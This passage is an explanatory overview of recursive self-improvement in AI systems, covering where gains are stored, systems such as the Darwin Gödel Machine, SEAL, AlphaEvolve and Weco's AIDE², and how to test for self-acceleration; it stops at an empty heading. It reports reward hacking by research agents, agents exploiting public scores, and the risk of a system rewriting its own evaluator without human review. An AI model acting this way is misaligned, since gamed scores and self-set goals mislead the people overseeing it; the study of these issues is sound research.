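*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and compares how long different kinds of gain last. When a model criticises and revises its own draft, the draft improves, but the gain is lost when the task ends. Temporary changes to the weights last for a session, while changes to the harness can build up indefinitely.

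### Where a gain can go

A system can store a gain in seven places:

| Place | What changes | Time for one cycle | How far the gain spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills | Text or small programs that the system looks up later | Minutes | Tasks where the system finds and uses them | Delete them |
| Harness | The code that controls tools, memory and checks | Hours | Every task that uses the harness, sometimes with other models too | Restore an earlier version |
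| Training data | The examples a model learns from | Hours to months, because a model has to train on them | Every model that trains on them | Remove the examples and train again |
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model | Minutes to hours for a small change | Every answer the model gives | Restore a saved copy |
| Evaluator | The test or judge that decides what to keep | Hours to weeks | Every later decision | Restore the old one and recheck what the new one accepted |
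| Computing infrastructure | Low-level code, scheduling or chips | Days for code, years for chips | Every job that uses it | Restore the old code (a finished chip can't be changed) |
| Successor model | The whole model | Months | Everything the new model does | Go back to the old model, though the training cost is lost |

Writing notes is the fastest way for a system to save a gain, but notes help only if the system finds the right one and follows it. A skill, such as a saved program for comparing two training runs, is more dependable because it works the same way each time. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while solving a software problem.

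A better evaluator makes later choices more accurate, though it doesn't improve any existing result. If it halves the random error in each score, the same computers can check four times as many ideas for gains of a given size. A worse evaluator does lasting damage. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential case in their survey to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review.

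The places where a system stores its gains also differ in whether their contents survive when a new model replaces the old one. Notes, harness code, training data, evaluators and infrastructure can pass to the new model, but direct edits to the old model's weights can't, because the new model has different weights. A system that stores its discoveries only as weight edits would have to rediscover them after each replacement.

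### Harness code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that stores its gains in its harness. They started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and tools for running commands and editing files. The agent's job was to solve programming problems. Its harness is also a program, so they assumed that an agent that got better at the job would also get better at rewriting its harness.

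Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

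After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and to try several solutions and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or about four hours per new agent. The system tested the most promising agents on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain a gain of 30 points.

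Two comparisons support the design. In one, the original agent made every change, so the agent doing the rewriting never improved. Gains came early and then quickly tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and a bad change made later improvements harder to find. With the full archive, the system could go back to any earlier agent. It could also build on agents that scored lower than their parents, and the best agent has two such ancestors.

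The improved harness also helped models that the system hadn't used during the search. Compared with the original harness, it raised the share of the SWE-bench problems solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. A harness improvement can therefore still help after the model is replaced, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the new model.

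The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its model's weights or the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves.

### Weights through training data: SEAL

A system can also change its weights by training on material it writes itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called SEAL. The model reads a passage and must later answer questions about it without seeing it again.

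In SEAL's inner loop, the model writes a list of facts that follow from the passage, and a short training run on that list adjusts the model. The adjusted model then answers the questions. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each passage, and SEAL trains it to write more like the one that led to the best answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed training procedure uses to update the model.

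Zweiger and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, on one passage at a time and on 200 passages together:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage (%) | Correct answers, 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own lists, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
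| The passage and its own lists, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from how the model rewrote the material. After two rounds, its lists for single passages were about as good as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This matters for the definition of self-acceleration because lists from GPT-4.1 would be an outside resource. But SEAL still depends on people for the questions and answers that measure whether a list worked.

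Testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds. A round of the outer loop tested five lists for each of 50 passages, so it would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

SEAL's two loops produce different gains, and only one lasts. The inner loop teaches the model facts from a passage by adapting its weights, but *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) notes that SEAL discards those weights after each episode. The outer loop teaches the model to write useful lists, and that skill stays in the model. A system meant to accumulate knowledge would have to keep both.

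### Direct edits to the weights: Self-Rewriting

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how to change each weight. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had a model with 27 billion parameters write the changes itself. They gave it access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a Python session, and let it run itself up to 20 times to test its ideas.

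In one session, the model noticed that most of its failures came from answers that never finished. It compared its internal activity on 20 finished answers with its activity on 20 unfinished ones and found the average difference, a direction u. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices in an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

Here W is a matrix of weights, u is a vector of length 1, and uuᵀW is the part of W's output that points along u. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Another session found that adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. The sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on one chip, and the changes don't increase the compute needed for later answers.

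Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit after a check on reserved problems, and each of the other three edits was better than the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so the later edits didn't build on the earlier ones. If the sessions were independent, three edits would come in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can find useful changes to its own weights, but not that those changes accumulate.

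Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, accumulates its gains. In each generation, a model of the same size writes eight candidate edits, and the system permanently applies the best one if it improves the score on a hidden set of problems. The edited model then writes the next candidates. Over five generations, the gains on the hidden set were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, for a total of 2.5. The total gain was only 1.45 points on a separate test that was not used to choose the edits. Picking the best of eight noisy scores would inflate the gain on the hidden set. The experiment had no comparison in which the original model wrote every edit, so we can't tell whether the edited models were better at editing.

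Weight edits are easy to reverse if people keep the old weights. SELFWRITE also stores each accepted edit as a program. People can read the program to see which weights changed, but it may not show every effect on the model's behaviour.

Small models were much worse at this. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them. The 9-billion-parameter model's edit reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy.

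### Infrastructure: AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that stores some of its gains in the computing infrastructure. People mark the code it may change and write a program that scores the result. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and a database supplies good earlier versions as material for the next proposals.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and divides each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing their size. It used half of the matrix sizes that engineers had collected from real use, and the other half was held out for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

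The difference arises because the kernel does only part of the work:

saving in total time = kernel's share of total time × (1 − 1/speed-up)

If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must originally have taken about 5.3% of the training time. Making it twice as fast would have saved 2.7%, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5.3%. AlphaEvolve would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and they would have to come from many different parts of the process.

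AlphaEvolve achieved an even larger speed-up, 32%, on FlashAttention, a kernel for GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use. But that version of the kernel was for running a finished model, so it didn't contribute to the 1% saving in training. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines may have been worth more, even though it recovered only 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, because it helps every kind of work in the data centres. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that rule had been in use for over a year.

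These savings feed back into AlphaEvolve because it uses Gemini models, which now train slightly faster, but a 1% saving makes the feedback loop very weak. AlphaEvolve also saves engineers time. Novikov and colleagues say optimising the kernel used to take several months and now takes days, while Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it used to take weeks. If a shortage of engineers' time had been delaying new training methods, removing that delay could speed up research far more than the 1% saving.

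Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve for the scheduling problem over a method that trains a neural network, partly because engineers can read and debug the code it writes. The new scheduling rule is a few lines long, so restoring the old one is easy. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future TPU. Every chip of the new design would have that improvement, but a mistake would be much harder to undo after manufacturing.

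### Waiting for a successor

A successor model can combine gains from better data, faster training infrastructure and an improved harness. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) studied the data part of this by having a model add its own training material to a fixed collection of human text, without learning from a stronger model.

The disadvantage of storing a gain in a new model is the delay. Suppose a company starts training a new model every six months, and each training run takes three months. If a discovery comes at a random time, the next run starts three months later on average and finishes three months after that, so the system benefits after an average of six months. A change to the harness could help within hours. A company can do both, for example by using a new technique in the harness immediately and later training the next model to do the same thing without help.

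### Testing a change instead of proving it

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The value of each outcome depends on a goal that people write into the program.

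Nobody has found a practical way to prove in advance that a change will improve a modern AI system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool could help, but it could also confuse a model that learned to work with a different one. Proving that it helps would require predicting how a model with billions of weights would behave with the tool on every future task. Current systems instead add the tool, run some tests and keep it if the score is good enough.

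Replacing proofs with tests gives up three things, most obviously certainty. If one in 20 accepted changes does harm that the tests miss, a system has about a 50% chance of containing a harmful change after 14 accepted changes, and a 98% chance after 80. Hidden tests reduce this risk, so SELFWRITE uses them, as does AIDE², a system that rewrites research agents. But these tests still cover only a sample of what the system will do.

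Ordinary tests also miss most of a rewrite's later effects, so they would accept a change that helped today but made further improvement impossible. A Gödel machine would reject that change, because expected utility includes a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers, tries to account for some of these effects by judging an agent by its descendants.

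Finally, a test score is only a stand-in for the goal. Zhang and colleagues assume that solving coding problems reflects the ability to improve a coding agent. A Gödel machine wouldn't need that assumption because it reasons about its actual goal. But if that goal leaves out something people care about, the machine could make a change that provably serves the goal and that people would consider harmful.

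Besides being possible, testing has the large advantage of letting a system try changes that nobody can justify in advance, including those that caused temporary setbacks in the best agent's ancestry. A system that required proof that each change would help would probably have made none of the changes that took the Darwin Gödel Machine from 20% to 50%.

### Forgetting

New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL by giving it one passage after another and keeping the changes to its weights. After each update, they asked it about every passage so far. Its accuracy on the older passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. They hadn't trained SEAL to preserve old knowledge, and they suggest penalising updates that make earlier answers worse.

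Detecting forgetting takes more work as a system learns more. If a system learns one passage per update and checks every passage learned so far each time, 100 updates require 5,050 checks, and 200 require 20,100. Checking a random sample reduces the work but may miss the loss of a rarely used skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the worst form of forgetting by discarding any agent that can no longer edit code, but it has no similar protection for abilities outside its tests.

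### Degraded training data

A model that trains on its own output can gradually lose rare knowledge. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and the models get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

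Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this loss. Checking the new material also helps. Chen and colleagues found that training on self-generated data works in areas such as code and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers, but degrades elsewhere. However, checking for correctness doesn't preserve variety. A checker will accept 1,000 solutions that all use the same method, and a model trained on them may stop using other methods.

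The effects of bad data are also hard to remove. Deleting the data doesn't change the models that have already learned from it, and those models may have written training data for the next generation. To undo the damage, people need to know which model wrote each example and retrain from the last unaffected model.

### Changes that interfere

Changes that help separately can do harm together, and a successful package can contain harmful parts. Fan and colleagues saw this when they filled eight rows of one matrix in a copy of their model with random noise, so that the copy solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy without knowing where the fault was. It found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also limited those of 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, whereas changing only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, close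 to the original model's 58.5%.

The model accepted the whole package because it did much better than the broken copy. To find the harmful parts, the model could have undone the change to each matrix in turn and tested the rest. But that would have taken 20 tests, all it was allowed for the session.

SEAL's results also suggest interference. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly when it learned one passage and 43.8% when it learned 200 together. Zweiger and colleagues think the updates for different passages probably interfered with each other. However, when the model learned from lists it had written before the outer loop, it scored slightly higher with 200 passages than with one, so interference can't be the only influence on the scores.

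Gains in different places can also overlap. If a new model design needs half as many of the matrix multiplications that AlphaEvolve sped up, the faster kernel saves only about half as much time. Engineers who measured the two savings separately and added them up would then overstate the total.

The safest approach is to test each change on top of everything the system has already accepted, as SELFWRITE does. It applies only one of its eight candidates per generation, because the others might not help once that one is in place. This keeps changes in the same generation from interfering with each other, but if three of the eight would have worked well together, the system benefits from only one and has to rediscover or retest the other two.

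## Testing whether an improved system improves faster

A system that keeps its gains gets better at its tasks. To accelerate, it also has to get better at finding new gains. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because a system that always searches the same way can also raise its score if it sometimes finds improvements and keeps them.

### The decisive test

In the most direct test, experimenters have the original system and the improved one each try to further improve copies of the same program. Both systems get the same resources and make several independent attempts. The experimenters compare how much each system improved the program relative to the resources it used, including those used to produce and check ideas that failed. If the improved system does better, they repeat the comparison with its successors.

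Both systems have to start from the same program because improvements usually get harder to find. If each system worked on itself, the improved one would have the harder job and might look worse despite being the better improver. But a real self-improving system does have that harder job, so the experimenters need to measure the difficulty too. They can do this by having both systems work on both programs. With invented costs for one improvement of a fixed size, the results might be:

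| | Cost on the original program | Cost on the improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Original system does the work | $100 | $130 |
| Improved system does the work | $80 | $104 |

The improved system gets 25% more improvement per dollar than the original system on either program. But for both systems, an improvement to the improved program costs 30% more than one to the original program. In a normal run, the original system would spend $100 on improving the original program, and the improved system would then spend $104 on improving the improved one. Progress is therefore slowing down even though the system has become better at improving programs. To accelerate, it would have to become more than 30% better. The returns to research, r, summarise the same comparison of speed and difficulty for a whole field.

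The experimenters need to test several generations because a system may get better at improving itself once and then stop getting better at it. For example, a system that learns to run its experiments in parallel can't learn that a second time.

### One agent rewriting another

The startup Weco has come closest to running this test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another.

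In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise. It repeatedly edits and runs the code until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its model use and running its programs. It then submits one solution. The tasks come from three areas: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other AI systems.

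In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. AIDE² runs the rewritten agent on every task several times and averages the results to get its grade. It keeps the rewrite only if this grade is the highest so far. The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years, proposed the rewrites.

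The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner loop on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well as more expensive models within the tasks' budgets. Grading a rewrite costs much more than proposing it, so saving money on the inner model matters more than saving on the outer one.

Hidden scoring protects against some kinds of false progress. The inner agent sees only a public score while it works, but its grade comes from private data. A rewrite that only makes the agent better at exploiting the public score therefore doesn't raise its grade. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score, so without the private data AIDE² might have accepted many of them. The fixed budgets also prevent a rewrite from winning by using more resources. However, the outer agent sees the private grades, and AIDE² uses them to choose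 among many candidates, so they are not a held-out test of the winning agent.

### Eight days, seven accepted rewrites

In the main run, AIDE² tested 99 proposed rewrites in eight days, or just under two hours each. It accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. In two more complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues treat the repeated improvements as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If all 100 agents in a run were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, a new best grade would still appear about four times on average after the first, close to the 4.3 that the three runs averaged.

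The outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because they played no part in choosing the agents. The subscripts in the table give the step in the run that produced each agent, and the ± figures are standard errors:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest rating) | MLE-Bench (percentile, from 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (% improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
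| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅, the final agent, beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks by more than chance can easily explain. The weather result is the most surprising, because the run included no weather forecasting. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ both found the same family of changes to the forecasting program in every attempt, while the other two agents each found a comparable solution at most once. However, the weather benchmark contains only one task, and each agent had only three attempts.

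The comparison with the human-built agent is less one-sided. AIDE₈₅ clearly won on ALE-Bench and probably on weather forecasting, but its leads on the other two are no larger than about one standard error. The human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀ on ALE-Bench, so beating it there is weak evidence of how AIDE² compares with two years of engineering.

Most of the changes affected how the agent searches and what it keeps in memory. AIDE₀ always builds on its best solution so far, and its prompts include its entire history. AIDE₈₅ divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It favours the strategies that have done well but keeps trying the others, and every five steps it continues its best solution with a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter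 than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

Some of the new code had no effect. One rule was meant to stop AIDE₈₅ from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the outside tests, the rule never changed the agent's choice. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the evolved agents matter, which makes them harder to maintain.

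Reward hacking fell during the run, although AIDE² never measured it. To test for it, the team had each agent make kernels faster in isolation, then put those kernels into programs that train models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in real training. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

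There were only 38 cases, so AIDE₈₅'s advantage over the human-built agent comes from about three of them. The fall from 55% to 32%, about nine cases, is more convincing. The measure also includes failures that involve no attempt to cheat, because a kernel can work well in isolation but badly in a larger program. Whether or not the failures come from cheating, a lower rate means the agent's measured gains are more likely to be real.

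### Why the main run isn't evidence of self-acceleration

The human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites, and each accepted rewrite became the code it edited next. Srikanth and colleagues therefore call the process recursive self-improvement. But the run doesn't meet the usual definition, because none of the seven improved agents made the next improvement. The human-built agent stayed the same and every candidate had the same budget, so earlier discoveries couldn't make that agent better at proposing rewrites.

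The timing shows no sign of acceleration either. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and the last 14 proposals failed.

Equal gaps would not mean equal progress, because some rewrites help more than others. The outside benchmarks give a rough measure of progress. On ALE-Bench, the agents gained 177 points over the first 47 steps and 77 over the next 38, so the gain per step fell from 3.8 points to 2.0. The FML-Bench score rose by 4.7 points in the first period and 0.2 in the second, while the other two scores fell slightly in the second. One would expect this slowdown from a fixed proposer if the easiest improvements came first.

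### When an improved agent took over

Weco also tried using one of its discovered agents as the improver, in what Srikanth and colleagues call the ignition test. Each of the six 50-step runs started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be rewritten. AIDE₄₇ proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other three. This is one column of the decisive test, with two improvers working on the same program.

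The average final grades were almost the same, 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. But AIDE₄₇'s runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's. If that difference is real, AIDE₄₇ improved the agent about twice as fast.

The final grades may not reflect a real difference in ability. The main run ended at 0.778, so all three averages are within 0.004 of each other. The tasks and the inner model may leave little room for improvement above 0.78. If so, a better improver would reach that limit sooner but not exceed it, and speed would be a more informative measure than the final grade.

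Three runs with each agent are too few to establish a difference in speed. Even if all three of AIDE₄₇'s runs had been faster than the other agent's three, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two agents were equally good. Chance affects each run in several ways. The inner agent's search can go well or badly, its solution can receive a lucky score, and a rewrite that AIDE² accepts by mistake becomes the basis for everything after it. Several rejected rewrites were only 0.004 to 0.007 below the best grade, which Srikanth and colleagues consider small compared with the variation between runs. They say it would be prohibitively expensive to do more runs and test each final agent on the outside benchmarks.

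Even a clear result would not have shown whether self-improvement made the agent better at improving agents, because the trial compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent rather than with AIDE₀, the agent AIDE² originally set out to improve. AIDE₄₇ might be a far better improver than AIDE₀ and still only match the human-built agent, which took two years to engineer. Weco's comparison is the right one for a company deciding which agent to put in charge, but to measure the effect of self-improvement, the team would have had to let AIDE₀ propose rewrites too.

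There are also reasons a better research agent might not be a better improver. AIDE₄₇ uses much shorter prompts than AIDE₀, which lets it make more attempts on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, however, the number of steps was fixed and grading accounted for most of the cost, so shorter prompts could help very little. Some harness gains also shrink with stronger models. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ did clearly better than AIDE₀ with Gemini 3 Flash, but with Claude Fable 5 the two scored within a standard error of each other. On ALE-Bench, the gains carried over to all three models the team tried.

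### Weco's levels

Weco uses four levels to describe progress towards self-acceleration. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese overview of the field, lists them, and Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post, gives Weco's names for two of them:

| Level | What it requires | Status of AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the improvement loop, but people improve the system faster | Passed |
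| 1, "Net Positive" | Self-improvement is a better deal than human research and development | Weco says it has reached this level |
| 2, "Ignition" | The improved agent is a better improver | Tested, with no clear result |
| 3 | Progress keeps speeding up on the same budget | Not tested |

In the table of invented costs, the system reaches Level 2 because the same job costs $80 instead of $100. It doesn't reach Level 3, which is self-acceleration, because its next improvement costs $104. According to Noqta, Weco said it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

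The case for Level 1 depends on comparing eight days of computing with two years of human work. But those two years produced the agent that proposed every rewrite during the eight days, so a company without such an agent couldn't have made the same run. The result is strong evidence that a good research agent can quickly extend its builders' work, and weaker evidence that it could have replaced them from the beginning.

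### Two other attempts

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a more favourable comparison. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, its best SWE-bench score fell from 50.0% to 39.0% when the original agent made every change. This is the pattern one would expect if improved agents are better at making further improvements.

The 11-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, but that error accounts only for the choice of test problems, not for luck in the search. Experimenters can measure the effect of luck only by repeating the whole run. They would also need to equalise costs, because an agent that has learned to try several solutions and choose the best may spend more on each change.

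*Bilevel Autoresearch* tested whether a model could improve a search procedure while the search was running. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, started with Karpathy's autoresearch, a simple loop in which a model proposes a change to a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the prediction error falls. They added an outer loop in which the same language model read the code of the search, wrote a new way of choosing experiments and inserted it into the program. Each run had 30 training experiments, and each version of the system had three runs:

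| Version | Average reduction in error | Variation between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| With advice on which settings to try | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| With advice and new search code | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| With new search code only | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Almost all of the fivefold gain over the original search came from reducing the batch size, which allowed more training steps in five minutes. Batch size is the amount of text the model learns from in each step. The original search first tried a larger batch, which failed, and then kept returning to the same few ideas. One of the new procedures prevented the search from repeating recent choices, and another forced it to vary different settings.

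The last row of the table weakens this explanation, because two of those three runs also found the smaller batch even though their new search code was never successfully applied. Across the whole experiment, two of the three runs with advice and working new code found it, as did two of the nine runs without working new code. If the code had no effect, the three runs would still have done at least this well about 24% of the time.

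Qu and Lu say that each version needs at least ten runs and that they tested only one step of improvement, not a recursive process. They discarded an earlier run because a bug silently restored the original search code after every change. Anyone comparing two improvers should therefore record which version of the code actually ran. In their audit, Wang and colleagues found that the system judged its progress by a single score and had no independent validation.

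### The cost of checking

AIDE² gave every candidate agent the same budget, but that budget doesn't measure the resources used to find the winner. These include the resources used to test all 99 rewrites, 92 of which failed. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of overhead for several methods that improve an agent's harness, skills or memory while it works. It defines the RSI tax as the number of tokens used to improve the agent, including failed attempts, rather than to do its tasks.

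Agents attempted 105 tasks on software projects and 89 on a command line, with two models. The agents could learn only from tasks they had already finished, and repeating a task didn't change its original score. Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, tested possible changes by running the agent again on earlier tasks. In every setting, all three used more tokens on improving the agent than on the tasks themselves. Checking changes accounted for 74.8% of those improvement tokens for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI.

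For comparison, the team built an agent that only kept a note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, a model revised the note using any recent failures, without testing whether the new note was better. This agent matched or beat the other three methods in every setting while using 65.6–71.0% fewer tokens on average. Revising the note took less than 0.4% as many tokens as the tasks themselves.

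On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the trade-off looked like this:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens for tasks (millions) | Tokens for improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7 | 185.6 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5 | 184.1 | 578.5 |
| Simple notes | 78.7 | 214.4 | 0.3 |

Meta-Harness produced the more efficient agent, which used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with notes. At that rate, however, it would take about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the improvements used, and the test had only 89. A method that uses many tokens to improve an agent can still be worthwhile if people will use the improved agent for long enough.

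The comparison probably gives notes an advantage. Zhang and colleagues adapted the more resource-intensive methods to look for improvements after every four tasks and to test changes on only two to four earlier tasks. EvoSkill and RRSI were designed to improve an agent on a fixed collection of tasks before deployment, so they would incur the overhead of improving it only once. The results also come from a single ordering of the tasks, and in the table the agent with notes solved only one more task than Meta-Harness.

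Expensive checks make research judgement valuable for the same reason that slow laboratory tests do. With RRSI's costs, making proposals free would save only 6.4%, while doubling the share of proposals that succeed would roughly halve the cost of each improvement.

### Detecting a 20% gain in improving ability

A test that could settle the matter would have six parts:

1. Before starting, the experimenters choose the score, the budget and the boundary of the system.
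2. They choose an early and a late version of the agent as starting programs, with plenty of room for improvement in both.
3. The original and the improved system each work on both programs, in equal numbers of independent runs, using the same models and tasks.
4. Each run pays for everything it does, including failed proposals and grading.
5. The experimenters grade the final agents again on new tasks that neither system has used.
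6. They then repeat the comparison with the next generation.

Experimenters can use both starting programs without adding runs by starting half of each system's runs from the early version and half from the late one. They can then pool all of each system's runs to compare the two systems, or pool both systems' runs from each starting program to estimate how much harder improvement has become.

The number of runs depends mainly on how much the results vary. A standard rule of thumb gives the number each system needs:

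n = 16 × (c ÷ d)²

Here c is the standard deviation of the gain between runs, as a share of the average gain, and d is the difference to detect, which is 0.2 for a 20% improvement. With n runs each, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If each run has 50 proposals, as in Weco's trial, the requirements are:

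| Variation between runs | Runs for each system | Proposals to grade for both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 36 | 3,600 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 67% | 178 | 17,800 |

The last row uses the variation that Qu and Lu found with advice and new search code. Weco's trial had 300 proposals in total. With three runs per agent and 30% variation, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 70% or more. At Weco's pace, 3,600 proposals would take about 290 days one after another, or four days for the same computing bill if all 72 runs happened at once on separate machines.

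Some of the variation is easy to remove. Suppose the 30% comes from two independent sources, 24% from luck in the search and 18% from errors in grading the final agent. Grading each final agent four times and averaging the results would halve the grading error and reduce the total variation to about 26%. Each system would then need about 26 runs instead of 36, which saves 500 proposals but requires 78 extra gradings. Further grading would help less and less, because only more runs can average out luck in the search.

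A poor choice of measure can greatly increase the number of proposals the test needs. AIDE² accepted about 7% of its proposals in the main run. If an improver with a 20% advantage raised this to 8.4%, experimenters who counted only acceptances would need about 5,700 proposals from each system to detect the difference. Measuring the size of the gains uses more of the information in each run and prevents a system from scoring well by making many tiny improvements.

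Testing several generations also takes many runs. With 30% variation, comparing four successive improvers would take 144 runs, or 7,200 proposals. Comparing only the first and fourth would take far fewer. If each generation is 20% better at improving than the one before, the fourth will be 73% better than the first, and four or five runs of each could detect that difference. But this comparison can't distinguish steady gains from a single large one, so a claim of self-acceleration still needs the comparisons in between.

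## Adding agents and computing power

A test made up of 72 separate runs is easy to speed up because 72 machines can do the runs at the same time. Most research is harder to divide, but Mirendil's founders want to build systems in which doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the speed of solving a problem. According to Summify, they contrast this with human organisations, which can become less productive as they grow. They plan to learn how speed depends on size in small systems before building large ones.

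### Amdahl's law

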